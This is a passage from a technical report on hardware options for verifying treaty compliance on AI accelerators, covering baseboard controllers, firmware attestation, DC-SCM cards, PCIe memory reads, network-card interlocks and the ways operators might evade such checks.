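The BMC's legitimate functions also give the operator some influence over the evidence. An operator can lower an accelerator's power limit, which changes the power pattern of its work. A verifier would therefore want a record of every change to the limit. Blocker and colleagues also define Redfish commands that inject memory and PCIe errors for testing. An operator might use them to produce a real entry in the fault log and then blame the fault for missing data.

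Security flaws in a baseboard controller, such as those disclosed in the MI300X's in 2025, may let someone interfere with it without the operator's knowledge. A crash would leave a gap in a verification record, and corrupted data could make an honest operator look guilty. AMD's controller card also slides out after a technician removes a few screws, so an inspector would have to check both the card and its firmware.

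SPDM protects one kind of evidence, measurements of the accelerator's firmware, from a dishonest BMC. The accelerator holds a secret key, and its maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier sends the accelerator a new random number. The accelerator measures its firmware by hashing it, then returns the hashes with a signature that covers both the hashes and the random number. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

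The BMC and AMC can block this exchange, but they cannot forge an answer without the key or reuse an old one, because the random number would not match. The OCP specification requires the accelerator to take fresh measurements each time rather than return a stored result. But the BMC normally decides when to run the check, so a verification module would need a way to send its own random numbers at unpredictable times.

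The signature shows that an accelerator with a certified key answered, but not where it is. A dishonest operator could forward the verifier's request to a genuine accelerator in another building and send back its answer. If a Redfish entry gives a location, the specification requires it to identify the slot or port, but the controller supplies that information and does not have to sign it. Very strict time limits on the reply might expose some forwarding, but physical inspection and seals would be more reliable.

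The certificate also depends on the maker, which a rival state may distrust. SPDM 1.2 includes a command to install a new certificate, so inspectors could examine an accelerator and then install one issued by a joint treaty body. They would then not have to rely on the maker's list of genuine devices. But the secret key would still be inside the maker's chip, which could contain a hidden way to reveal it.

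Signed measurements provide almost no information about the workload. They cover the firmware, whereas the AI model and the program that trains it are ordinary data that the host sends later. An accelerator that trains a forbidden model and one that answers customers' questions would return the same hashes if they ran the same firmware. The OCP specification also does not require power, temperature or utilisation readings to be signed. DMTF's plans for the next version of MCTP make support for secured messages optional, and secured messages would protect a reading only until it reached the receiving controller. An operator's BMC could still change the reading before passing it on.

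Chipmakers could close part of this gap by writing firmware that signs its own performance counters. A verifier would use the signed measurement to identify the firmware and the signature on the counters to confirm that this firmware had produced them. Experts from both states could examine the firmware beforehand. The scheme would require every maker to change its firmware and use the same definition of each counter.

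## The OCP Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module

In many newer servers the BMC sits on a plug-in card called the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). OCP publishes the specification for the card and for the DC-SCI, which defines the connector and signals between the card and the server's main board. A verification module built as a DC-SCM would have a socket with a published specification, a power supply and the BMC's connections to the rest of the server.

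### Why the BMC moved onto a card

The main reason for moving the BMC to a separate card was the cost of circuit boards. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) explains that faster memory and PCIe links need main boards with more layers of wiring and a more expensive insulating material. The main board in Cloudflare's next servers needs at least 14 layers. The BMC's circuits are much slower and need only 8 or 10 layers of cheaper material, so putting them on their own card makes the expensive board smaller.

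A company can also keep the card when it moves to a new generation of servers, or replace the security chips without redesigning the main board. One firmware image can serve several server models, because it loads the right settings for each model at start-up.

*Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a card from Lenovo and Cloudflare with three main chips: an ASPEED AST2600 as the BMC, a security chip that checks firmware before it runs, and a programmable chip that handles slow signals. *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a card from Axiado, a maker of security chips. It combines the BMC and the security functions in one chip, which also has four small neural-network processors for spotting unusual traffic.

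### Size, connector and power

OCP defines the card by its connector and allows several shapes. Axiado's *Smart SCM Product Brief* (2024) lists a flat card of 90 × 120 mm and upright cards of 188 × 40 mm and 100 × 40 mm. The upright cards are low enough for the thinnest standard servers, which are 44.45 mm high. All these cards have room for a few small chips but not for the large processor an Interlock would need.

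Argus lies in the same plane as the main board and slides into a 168-contact connector on the board's edge. Two small screws hold it in place.

Four pins supply 12 volts and can carry 4.4 amps in total, or about 53 watts. Argus uses at most 19.8 watts, so the pins could also supply a 10-watt verification module. The server's standby supply may be a tighter limit. Nguyen and colleagues warn that many standby supplies cannot deliver the full power the card's specification permits.

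The card receives this power before the rest of the main board. In Argus, the security chip first checks its own firmware, the BMC's firmware and the host's boot firmware. The BMC then reads a small memory chip that identifies the main board, and the card switches on the board's standby circuits only after that. A verification module on the card could therefore keep recording while the host is off, as long as the server is plugged in. An unplugged server has only a coin-cell battery, which is enough to register that someone has opened the lid but not to run a processor.

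### What the DC-SCI carries

| Signals | Use in a server | Possible use for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two-wire buses (I2C and the newer I3C) | Power supplies, voltage regulators, drives, memory | Power and temperature readings |
| LTPI | Power, reset and status signals | A record of when the host was on or restarted |
| PCIe | Fast link between host and card | Possibly memory reads |
| USB 2.0 | Management of other parts of the server | Readings from an accelerator baseboard |
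| SPI buses | Boot firmware | A check of which boot firmware the host loads |
| JTAG | Programming and debugging of chips | Detailed inspection, with full control |
| NC-SI | Use of the server's network card by the BMC | A way to send out signed records |
| Lid switch | Detection of an open chassis | Evidence of tampering |

The connector has pins for all the link types in the HGX baseboard's management interface (I2C, PCIe and USB 2.0), so a server maker could wire an accelerator baseboard directly to the card. Argus is designed for Cloudflare's general servers, and its bus assignments list no accelerators.

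LTPI stands for LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface. LVDS sends each signal over a pair of wires. A BMC and a main board exchange dozens of simple on-off signals, such as "reset the processor" or "power is stable". Giving each signal its own pin would use up much of the connector. LTPI sends them all over eight wires, with one pair for data and one for timing in each direction.

1. A programmable chip on the card reads the current state of each signal.
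2. It packs these states into a frame, in which each signal has a fixed position.
3. It encodes the frame, turning every 8 bits into 10, and sends it to the main board.
4. A second programmable chip on the main board decodes the frame and sets its own pins to match.

The same process runs in the other direction. According to Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* (2025), the frames occupy equal time slots, and a channel that needs more bandwidth gets more bits in each frame. Argus has 40 positions for on-off signals, including 16 for signals that must arrive with little delay. LTPI can also carry I2C, serial text and a maker's private signals. Both chips must use the same frame layout, because a bit that means "reset" on one board might mean something harmless on another.

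### The case for the DC-SCM as an attachment point

Petrie and Aarne consider the DC-SCM a relatively simple place to put a Guarantee Processor. The accelerators' performance does not depend on it, so engineers could modify it with less risk of disruption. An operator could replace it with a dedicated flexHEG version without replacing the main board. It already receives information about the board, such as power use. As elsewhere on the management path, however, its readings may be easier to fake.

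The argument about performance is sound, but replacing the card interrupts the workload. The DC-SCM specification does not support inserting or removing a card in a running server, and Lenovo's *Install the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* tells technicians to turn the server off and unplug it first. The interruption should be short, but it stops all the server's accelerators, and a data centre would have to repeat the process for each server.

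Petrie and Aarne also write that the card plugs in via PCIe and that engineers might be able to configure it to read the accelerators' memory. Kondapalli and colleagues describe Tahoe as plugging into a server's PCIe slots. However, the DC-SCI pin list shows that the card has its own type of slot and that PCIe, with up to seven lanes, is only one of the interfaces on the connector. Argus leaves five of these lanes unconnected. It uses one for messages between the host and the BMC, and another on which the BMC can control its own devices.

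In the pin list, all seven lanes connect to the host, so none leads directly to an accelerator. A request to read an accelerator's memory would have to pass through the host, and the host's software would have to permit it. This is possible in principle, but the DC-SCI does not provide for it. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode would also block the request.

The AST2600 is also slow at copying memory. It uses PCIe 2.0, so one lane carries about 500 megabytes a second, and copying the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 would take 160 seconds. Unless the job paused, the accelerator would overwrite much of that memory during the copy. The copy would then mix data from many moments, and a developer could hardly reproduce it for an audit. A card with a faster chip and four lanes of PCIe 5.0 could finish in about five seconds, if the main board connects those lanes.

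The card is therefore better suited to power, temperature and status readings than to memory snapshots. One card would cover all eight accelerators in a server.

### Incompatible versions and vendors

A card that follows the standard may not work in every server with the right connector. OCP released version 2.0 in July 2022 and version 2.1 in June 2023. Flex (2025), a hardware manufacturer, sells a separate card for each version. Flex specifies a main board with the "DC-SCI 2.1 Type 1 pin-out" for the newer card and one with the 2.0 pin-out for the older card. Lattice Semiconductor's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface Reference Design* already follows version 2.2.

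Cards of the same version differ too, because many pins have several permitted uses. The change log in *DC-SCI Pin Definition* shows how this happened. During 2021 the group moved pins or added alternative functions at the request of HPE, IBM and others, including one change for a single company that the log itself calls "very atypical". Argus and Tahoe both comply fully with the 2.0 pin list, yet they use some pins differently:

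| Pins | Argus | Tahoe |
|---|---|---|
| A33–A34, B33–B34 | PCIe lane controlled by the BMC | USB 3.0 |
| OA8–OA9, OB8–OB9 | Unconnected | Ethernet |
| OB11–OB12 | Unconnected | USB 2.0 |
| B28 | Main board's coin-cell battery | Unconnected |

If a server used the first group of pins to connect an accelerator baseboard to the BMC over PCIe, Argus might be able to read the baseboard, but Tahoe could not. The last row matters for tamper detection because Argus uses the battery to power the circuit that records the lid being opened while the server is unplugged. Tahoe would need another power source to do the same.

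The Open Compute Project warns that a newer variant of the connector does not work for a DC-SCM because it joins several ground pins together, though this is harmless for network cards.

Firmware adds another barrier. If an Argus card does not recognise the main board's identity record, it halts the normal start-up and loads a minimal configuration with the fans at 80%. A verifier's card would need settings, and possibly a different LTPI layout, for each main board. Reprogramming can solve part of this. Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) describes a programmable chip that rearranges the LTPI signals to match the board's description.

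Some manufacturers deliberately deviate from the standard. Supermicro's *DC-SCM Connector* describes a main board with a DC-SCM connector that takes a "Supermicro proprietary DC-SCM board". To build a replacement, an outsider would need to get the pin assignments from Supermicro or work them out through extensive measurement.

NVIDIA changed the card's shape instead. Petrie and Aarne report that the card in the NVL72 is 10% smaller than the standard one but has the same electrical interfaces, so engineers could use the same circuits on a smaller board. Axiado sells an even smaller card, 85.48 × 33.50 mm, for NVIDIA's MGX systems. It has no external ports, so a verification module built to the same design would have to send its records out through the server.

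### AI servers with a DC-SCM

Lenovo's *System I/O board replacement* identifies the system I/O board in the SR680a V3, an eight-accelerator server, as a DC-SCM. The SR650a V4 also has one, according to Lenovo's *System-board-assembly connectors*. The NVL72 racks use either NVIDIA's smaller version of the module or, in the Catalina racks, Meta's own control card.

One card could probably serve both NVIDIA and AMD accelerators in servers with the same main board. The card plugs into the main board, and the accelerators' own controller handles the differences between their baseboards. A chassis like Dell's XE9680, which accepts baseboards from several makers, would suit a shared card if it has a DC-SCI connector. The verification module would still need a separate dictionary of readings for each accelerator. An engineer could test whether one card serves both by comparing the part numbers of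 the control cards in one server maker's NVIDIA and AMD models.

It is unclear whether Huawei's Ascend servers have an equivalent card. The DC-SCI does not depend on one type of processor, and Flex advertises its cards for both x86 and Arm, the architecture of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. But a DC-SCM needs a matching connector on the main board. If Huawei solders the iBMC chip to that board, there is no card to replace. The service manual for each Atlas model should show whether the controller is a replaceable part or a component of the main board.

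Older servers can sometimes take a DC-SCM through an adapter. The OpenPOWER Foundation has published one for IBM's AC922 that accepts version 1.0 cards and is intended for software development.

### OBMF and a common protocol

Part of the incompatibility comes from the processors. Intel processors report their condition to the BMC over an interface called PECI, AMD processors use APML, and IBM asked for a third interface on some of the same pins. A card that works with all of these processors has to support all three interfaces.

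OCP is working on a shared replacement. Its *Open Boot and Management Framework (OBMF) Workstream* describes a protocol through which a BMC could communicate with any maker's processor during start-up and normal operation. The protocol should also run over different kinds of wiring and work with other devices, such as PCIe cards. It builds on the MCTP, PLDM and SPDM standards that BMCs already use to communicate with accelerators.

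The work is well advanced but unfinished. The main specification, which combines many separate interfaces into one, reached version 0.7.1 in October 2025. The specification for running it over MCTP was still a draft in March 2026, and the one for USB reached version 1.0 that April. At a 2026 summit, the group presented OBMF as a way to manage AI platforms.

If server makers adopt OBMF, a verification card could use one protocol with many main boards and would depend less on the layout of the LTPI signals. Existing servers would still need the old interfaces. OBMF also lets each maker add its own extensions. It does not cover firmware or electrical compliance, so two cards could still differ in both.

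### Who controls the card

The main objection to this attachment point is that a verifier's card could take over the server. The BMC's connections let it control the machine as well as monitor it. An Argus card can cut all power to the main board by withdrawing one signal. It can use JTAG to reprogram chips on the board and access the processor's debugging functions. The card also stores the host's boot firmware, so whoever controls the card can choose the first code the host runs.

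A state that accepted a rival's cards would risk having its whole fleet shut down in a crisis. Altered boot firmware could also help the rival steal model weights. Petrie and Aarne's design goals rule out hidden means of surveillance or control, but a card in this slot has the wiring for both. Leaving the operator in charge of the card avoids these risks, but then the verifier gets only the readings that the operator's BMC passes on.

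However, the two functions do not have to share a chip. The operator's BMC could keep running the server while a separate verification chip occupied a restricted part of the same card. Petrie and Aarne similarly propose using only a submodule of a component for flexHEG, which would make the design simpler to audit.

The verification chip would receive copies of the sensor traffic through one-way buffers. It would have no connection to the power, reset, JTAG or boot-firmware lines. Before installation, engineers from both states could check that the card lacks those connections and compare random samples with the published layout. A card with 8 or 10 layers is much easier to inspect than an accelerator or a full main board. Lenovo and Cloudflare have published Argus's circuit diagrams and parts list, which would give the two states a starting point.

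Argus already has a second chip on some of the relevant buses, a security chip that can monitor and filter traffic to and from the power supplies and voltage regulators. Microsoft describes a BMC that is similarly divided within a single chip, with a security section that monitors the rest over a one-way bridge. In both designs, the security component can also restrict the BMC, an ability that a treaty's verification chip would have to lack.

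This arrangement would improve the evidence as well as protect the operator. The verification chip would receive power readings directly from the bus, before the BMC's firmware could change them. But it would receive only the readings that the BMC requested. If the operator's BMC stopped requesting them, the chip could record that the readings had stopped but not the missing values. It also could not read encrypted messages, and the card would need a more complex tap if an accelerator's readings arrived over USB or PCIe.

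An agreement that requires enforcement would need to give the verification chip some control over the host. The states could limit the chip to a single output, such as the signal that makes the host reduce its power, and require both states' approval before the chip could use it. A mistake or hidden flaw in the chip would then do less damage than one in a full BMC.

### Removal and false readings

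An operator could replace the card with an ordinary one of the same type, but could not run the server without a card, because the server needs one to start. Argus has an internal lock, so a technician must open the chassis before sliding the card out. A seal on the chassis, the lid sensor and the gap in the verification chip's records would help expose a swap.

An operator that leaves the card intact but changes what it is connected to is a harder problem. Flex supplies an adapter board that lets its card run outside a server for testing. With similar equipment, an operator could move the verification card to a fake main board that replays plausible readings, and put an ordinary card in the real server. Argus includes an optional cryptographic check of the main board's identity, which would make this harder. But the keys would presumably come from the server maker, so an operator that designs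 its own servers could also issue keys for the fake board.

Even in the right server, the card measures only its own small supply current. The accelerators' power does not pass through the DC-SCI, so every reading of it comes from a sensor on another board, and the operator could replace that sensor with one that reports false values.

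## PCIe slots and network cards

If the accelerator board is left unchanged, a verification module gets closest to the workload's data in a PCIe slot or in place of a network card. A module in a PCIe slot may be able to read an accelerator's memory, and one that replaces a network card would handle the data that accelerators exchange with other servers.

### Reading accelerator memory from a spare slot

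Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write memory without a processor copying each byte. Network and storage cards use it to exchange data with accelerators, and a verification module could use it to take memory snapshots. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) explains how other companies' devices can access the memory of NVIDIA GPUs this way. The GPU maps part of its memory to a range of addresses on the PCIe bus, and the other device reads those addresses as if they were the server's main memory.

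1. A program on the host chooses a region of GPU memory and passes its address and size to the other device's driver.
2. That driver asks NVIDIA's driver to pin the region, which means keeping it in place, and receives a list of its physical addresses.
3. The driver loads the list into the device's DMA engine, the circuit that carries out transfers.
4. The device reads the data over PCIe, without a detour through main memory.
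5. The driver releases the region. If the program frees the memory or exits early, NVIDIA's driver withdraws access itself.

The procedure assumes that the program is meant to share its data with the device. By default, NVIDIA's driver accepts a request only from the process that owns the memory. An older method accepts any requester that has two secret tokens, but the owning process has to provide them. The operator's training software would therefore have to share its memory with the verification module, and it could share harmless data while hiding the rest. The module could require that the shared regions add up to nearly all of the accelerator's memory, but it would get the addresses from a driver that the operator controls.

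The window may also be smaller than the memory behind it. NVIDIA lists window sizes from 256 megabytes on some old models to 16 gigabytes or more on some data-centre models. With a small window, the module would have to access the memory in pieces, and pinning each piece can take milliseconds.

NVIDIA's instructions cover only its own GPUs. AMD's MI300X also reaches other servers through PCIe network cards, so AMD has the same reason to let those cards read accelerator memory. Gaudi 3 and the Ascend 910 have their own Ethernet ports, so Intel and Huawei have less need to allow this. An engineer could find out what each driver permits by putting a programmable card in one server of each make and trying to read a known pattern from the accelerator's memory. The same card could then work with several makers' accelerators, using different driver software for each. Linux drivers can share memory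 through a general mechanism called dma-buf, and NVIDIA's software can already export GPU memory through it.

Many servers have room for such a card. Petrie and Aarne note that each NVL72 tray has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. However, NVIDIA does not guarantee that direct access works on every Arm server, and the NVL72's Grace processors are Arm-based, so direct access would need to be tested on an actual tray.

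The slot's position also matters because NVIDIA requires the card and the GPU to share a root complex, the part of the host from which the PCIe links branch out. Access is fastest when only PCIe switches are between them. A route through a host processor works, but reads can be much slower, and a route from one processor to another may be unreliable. In a server with two host processors and four accelerators attached to each, one card might reach only half the accelerators, in which case the server would need two cards.

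Power is the easiest requirement to meet. A standard slot supplies 75 watts, which is enough for a module with a fairly fast processor. A drive slot supplies less, but that should be enough for a module that only copies and hashes data. The module would need a battery to keep recording while the server was off, although an accelerator without power does no work that would need recording.

The operator would also take a risk by allowing the card. A server normally has an IOMMU, a unit that translates the addresses each device uses and restricts which memory the device can reach. NVIDIA's method works only if the operator turns the IOMMU off or sets it to pass addresses through unchanged. The card might then be able to read or overwrite other memory in the server, including data the agreement doesn't cover.

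### Why confidential computing blocks the reads

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the server's operator by running the customer's software in an encrypted virtual machine. The virtual machine treats most of the server as untrusted, including any verification card. Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that holds only encrypted copies.

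NVIDIA (2025) lists direct access by other devices as incompatible with confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The restriction also applies to a mode that places all eight GPUs of a Hopper server in one virtual machine. In that mode, the GPUs can exchange data only over NVLink, and this traffic is unencrypted.

An agreement that relied on memory snapshots would therefore require operators to turn confidential computing off. A developer who fears the theft of its model weights would object, especially if the card came from a rival state. Petrie and Aarne expect that NVIDIA may have to allow direct access anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers, which would remove the conflict.

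NVIDIA also describes direct access with encryption on the PCIe link, based on the TDISP and IDE standards. TDISP lets a virtual machine check a device before trusting it, and IDE encrypts the traffic between them. A verification card that supported both might qualify as a trusted device. But the virtual machine could still reject it, so the agreement would have to require the developer's software to accept the card.

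### How long a copy takes

The choice of link determines whether a module can copy an accelerator's whole memory or only sample it. The minimum copying time is the amount of data divided by the link's speed in one direction. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and PCIe 5.0 x16 carries about 63 gigabytes a second each way, so a full copy takes at least 80 ÷ 63, or about 1.3 seconds.

| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to copy 80 GB | Time to copy 32 KB |
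|---|---|---|---|
| I2C at 400 kHz | 50 KB/s | About 18 days | 0.7 seconds |
| USB 2.0 | 60 MB/s | 22 minutes | 0.5 milliseconds |
| PCIe 2.0 x1 | 500 MB/s | 160 seconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| PCIe 5.0 x16 | 63 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | 0.0005 milliseconds |

These limits reflect only the raw speed of each link and do not show that a link gives access to accelerator memory. The HGX H100 board's management interface includes the first three links, but NVIDIA's public specification describes no way to read memory contents over them. Copying would also take longer than the raw speeds imply, because every protocol uses part of the link's capacity for addresses and error checks.

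The job would have to pause even for the fastest copy, because an H100 can read or write almost 4 terabytes in 1.3 seconds, nearly 50 times its memory's capacity. Pausing for a second or two at random moments, a few times a day, would barely affect the operator, but a 22-minute pause would be a serious burden.

A module could avoid long copies by checking small samples. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, and that the Guarantee Processor recompute randomly chosen parts of the results. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices stored at two bytes per number, so that each takes up about 134 megabytes. To check one entry of the product, the module needs only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, which together take up 32 kilobytes. It multiplies the numbers in pairs, adds up the results and compares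 the sum with the entry in the accelerator's memory.

The module has to read the row and the column before the accelerator overwrites them. NVIDIA guarantees a consistent order between DMA transfers and the GPU's own work only when the host submits new work or waits for earlier work to finish. The checks would have to happen at those moments, so the developer's software would need to cooperate with the module. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating a language for these declarations and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years.

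An operator might still feed the module false data. The driver could direct it to the wrong region, or a modified component on the PCIe route could answer in the accelerator's place. Petrie and Aarne leave open how to make such reads more trustworthy, but suggest comparing them with other evidence, such as power use and network traffic, since an operator would have to keep its false data consistent across all of it. The operator could also remove the card. The server would run normally without it, so the agreement would have to treat an unexplained gap in the record as a violation.

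### The network card as an interlock

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outsiders to turn into an interlock on the data path. It already sits between the accelerators in one server and those in another, and operators can often replace it. Modern NICs have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and use DMA to read accelerator memory during normal operation. A single card could therefore monitor network traffic and check samples of memory.

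In the simplest version, the Guarantee Processor reads a small fraction of the data from a buffer as it passes through the NIC. A stronger version also controls the encryption keys, which lets it determine which accelerators can work together:

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data, using a unique identity for each.
2. Each Guarantee Processor finds the devices to which it will send data.
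3. It obtains their public keys from a table on the device or from an outside authority. The authority can refuse a connection or limit its duration and bandwidth.
4. It generates a random session key for its own outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this key separately for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. Each recipient decrypts the key and can check that the connection has approval.
7. The NICs load the keys into their encryption circuits, and the job begins.

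A server outside the approved group would receive only unreadable data. The scheme could therefore limit the number of accelerators in one job, and the authority would have a record of every cluster. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators at once. A compromised recipient could use that key to impersonate the sender. Petrie and Aarne would reduce this risk by having each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key. Some network switches add up data as it passes through them, and these would have to join the scheme because they cannot add encrypted numbers.

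### What the encryption would cost

The estimate of 75 operations per byte, which also underlies the figures for the interposers and edge devices, is for AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and lets the recipient detect changes to it. AES with a 256-bit key uses 14 rounds of about four operations each, which Petrie and Aarne round to 50 operations per byte. They add another 50%, or 25 operations per byte, for detecting changes.

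This rate gives about 3% of an H100's peak operations for NVLink traffic and 0.5% for PCIe. The printed formula for PCIe contains an error, because it uses the memory's speed of 3,000 gigabytes a second. The correct speed, 128 gigabytes a second, gives the stated result:

128 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%.

A NIC has less to encrypt. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 handles up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, a second. Encrypting data at that rate would take 7.5 × 10¹² operations a second, a little under 0.4% of an H100's peak. The card has its own encryption circuits, so this work does not use the accelerator's capacity. The delay can also be short, because AES-GCM produces a stream of random-looking bits that does not depend on the message. The hardware can prepare this stream in advance and combine it with the data on arrival.

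Dedicated circuits may also make encryption practical on faster links. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. This would not help a verifier who lacks the keys, but it suggests that the slowdown from encryption is a smaller obstacle than access.

### Amazon's network cards

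Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon has replaced NVIDIA's network cards with another manufacturer's in its NVL72 racks, which are among NVIDIA's densest systems. They also describe Nitro, Amazon's system for keeping customers' virtual machines apart, which moves security-sensitive work from the main processors to the network card. Amazon thus uses network cards as a security boundary on a large scale, which is close to what an interlock would do.

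The precedent is weaker for a treaty. Amazon runs these data centres itself, so its own card could not serve as independent evidence against it. A verifier's card would have to work with the software each large operator uses to set up its clusters, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing this software to be possible but costly. Newer racks may also be harder to change, since customers may not replace the main NIC boards in Vera Rubin.

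Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 2–4 person-years to study existing NICs and 10–40 to design an open-source Guarantee Processor that other companies could build into their own NICs. They estimate that their whole development plan would cost $10–100 million. If the design were easy to integrate, it could be deployed within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until accelerator makers included the design in new products.

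### OCP NIC 3.0

Network cards have the most successful common standard in this part of the server. The Open Compute Project's *OCP NIC 3.0 Design Specification* (2019) defines a small card of 76 × 115 mm and a large one of 139 × 115 mm, and a large slot accepts either. The small card has a 168-pin connector that carries up to 16 PCIe lanes and 80 watts. The large card can use a second connector, for up to 32 lanes and 150 watts in total.

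The main connector also carries management signals, including USB 2.0 and a two-wire bus for sensor readings. A verification module on the card could therefore communicate with the BMC without extra wiring. The specification defines a power mode for when the host is off, in which the card might be able to keep a basic record.

The format has worked because competitors wrote it together, including the NIC makers Broadcom, Intel, Marvell and Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and the server makers Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Quanta. Dell Technologies dates the first production cards to 2019. The Open Compute Project's *Server/NIC* page offers mechanical drawings, thermal models and test equipment designs, which would save the designers of a verification card a lot of work.

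NVIDIA now sells its ConnectX-8 in a taller version of the small OCP 3.0 format, and Huawei lists an OCP network card for one of its Atlas 800 servers. A verification card in this format might therefore fit both NVIDIA and Huawei machines, which share no accelerator socket. An engineer would first have to check which OCP version Huawei uses, because 3.0 is incompatible with the previous version.

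A verification module in this format would not have to be a working NIC. The specification mentions other possible uses, such as storage and accelerator cards, but does not define them. A module that only reads memory could occupy a spare OCP slot and leave the existing NICs in place. An interlock would have to replace the existing NICs and match their speed. Its Guarantee Processor would also have to share the card's 80 watts with the network circuits.

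The fastest NICs are outgrowing the small card. The Open Compute Project's *OCP NIC Community Update* (2025) explains that the existing formats are a poor fit for the very fast NICs that connect GPUs, and compares several alternatives:

| Format | Size of card | PCIe lanes | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCP NIC 3.0, tall small card | 76 × 115 mm | 16 | 80 W |
| OCP NIC 3.0, double-width card | 157.55 × 115 mm | 32 | 150–160 W |
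| PMM, from the storage industry body SNIA | 120 × 167 to 120 × 230 mm | 32 | 600 W |
| Possible new format | Undecided | 64 | 450–600 W |

Broadcom, Dell and NVIDIA were working out what a new format would need. Large cloud companies and major suppliers also use unpublished formats. Cooling is another difficulty because the OCP cards rely mainly on air. In July 2025 the group was still studying whether a small card could work with the cold plate it would need in a fanless tray like Vera Rubin's. The common card therefore suits ordinary air-cooled servers better than the newest racks.

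### Removing or bypassing the card

How easily an operator could remove the card depends on its faceplate. The small OCP card's faceplate has a pull tab, an ejector lever or an internal lock. The first two let a technician remove the card from outside the server. With the internal lock, the technician has to release a catch inside the chassis, so one seal on the chassis could protect the card. The large card has no internal-lock version.

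If an operator replaced one interlock with an ordinary NIC, the server could no longer decrypt data from the rest of the cluster. Replacing every interlock would let the servers form a new cluster without them, but this would be hard to hide at scale because each replacement would break a seal and leave a card missing.

A spare slot offers an easier way around the interlock, because an operator could leave the verified NIC in place, add an ordinary one and send the forbidden traffic through that. Inspectors would have to block or seal every free slot, or fill it with a verification card that reads memory. They would also have to check each server for network ports that are not in the declared design.

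### Built-in NICs

Some systems have no separate NIC to replace. The HGX B300 has its NICs on the baseboard, so NVIDIA would have to change the board or write new firmware for them. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware a possible option because NICs have their own processors, but the NIC's manufacturer has to sign it. Outside experts would also find it harder to verify how a proprietary chip runs the new code than to examine a simple processor built for the purpose.

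Gaudi 3 and the Ascend 910 can reach other servers through their own Ethernet ports, without a NIC. A device on the cable outside the server could monitor this traffic but could not use DMA to read the accelerator's memory and compare the two.

### Links that bypass the NIC

An interlock in the NIC also misses everything that travels over scale-up links, such as NVLink, AMD's Infinity Fabric and Huawei's UnifiedBus (UB). The importance of this gap depends on how many accelerators the links connect. Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations for one training run, a figure that Petrie and Aarne use as an example. Eight H100s in one server, each at its peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need

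10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 200 years. A developer who wanted to exceed the limit would have to combine many servers, and their traffic would pass through the NICs. The same holds for AMD's eight-accelerator servers. A rack of 72 accelerators as fast as the H100 would still take 22 years. Blackwell and Rubin chips are several times faster, so the margin is shrinking.

Huawei's largest systems have no such margin. An Atlas 950 accelerator has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If UB connected 8,192 of them, as Huawei originally announced, they could reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months without sending any intermediate results through a NIC. Huawei's product page now gives a maximum of 1,024 accelerators, which would take more than three years. In practice, training is well below peak speed, so all these times would be longer.

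The same NIC interlock would therefore subject the two sides of an agreement to different levels of scrutiny. It could detect a large training run spread across NVIDIA's eight-accelerator servers, but it might detect only the training data entering a Huawei system and the finished model leaving it. Inspectors would need a device on UB, or a lower cap on the number of accelerators UB may connect, to monitor the training inside that system.

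## Sensors on power feeds and taps on network fibre

A verification module doesn't need a chipmaker's connector if it measures the current in a power feed or the light in a network fibre. A current probe clamps around a conductor, and an optical splitter fits into ordinary fibre, so an engineer can install either without a pin list. But both are further from the workload than a card in a PCIe slot, and the server's layout still determines what a power reading covers.

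### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check each other's use of AI chips. They call each one a layer because it is meant to verify compliance even if the others fail.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chip | Signed logs of the chip's own work | A rival state may distrust the chip |
| 2. Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
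| 3. Analogue sensors | Power and other physical measurements, combined with re-runs of declared work | Imprecise; re-runs need computers that both sides trust |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| 5. Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| 6. National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for other countries to check |

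A probe on a power feed belongs to layer 3 and a tap on network fibre to layer 2, but each device is only part of its layer. Baker and colleagues treat sorting workloads into training and inference as a supplement, because it is too coarse to show whether a particular training run broke a rule. They also expect taps far from the chips to capture less of the traffic and mainly to support re-runs. The last three layers help to protect the devices. To reroute a power cable or lay a hidden fibre, an operator would need technicians, any of whom could report it.

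### A current probe on one card

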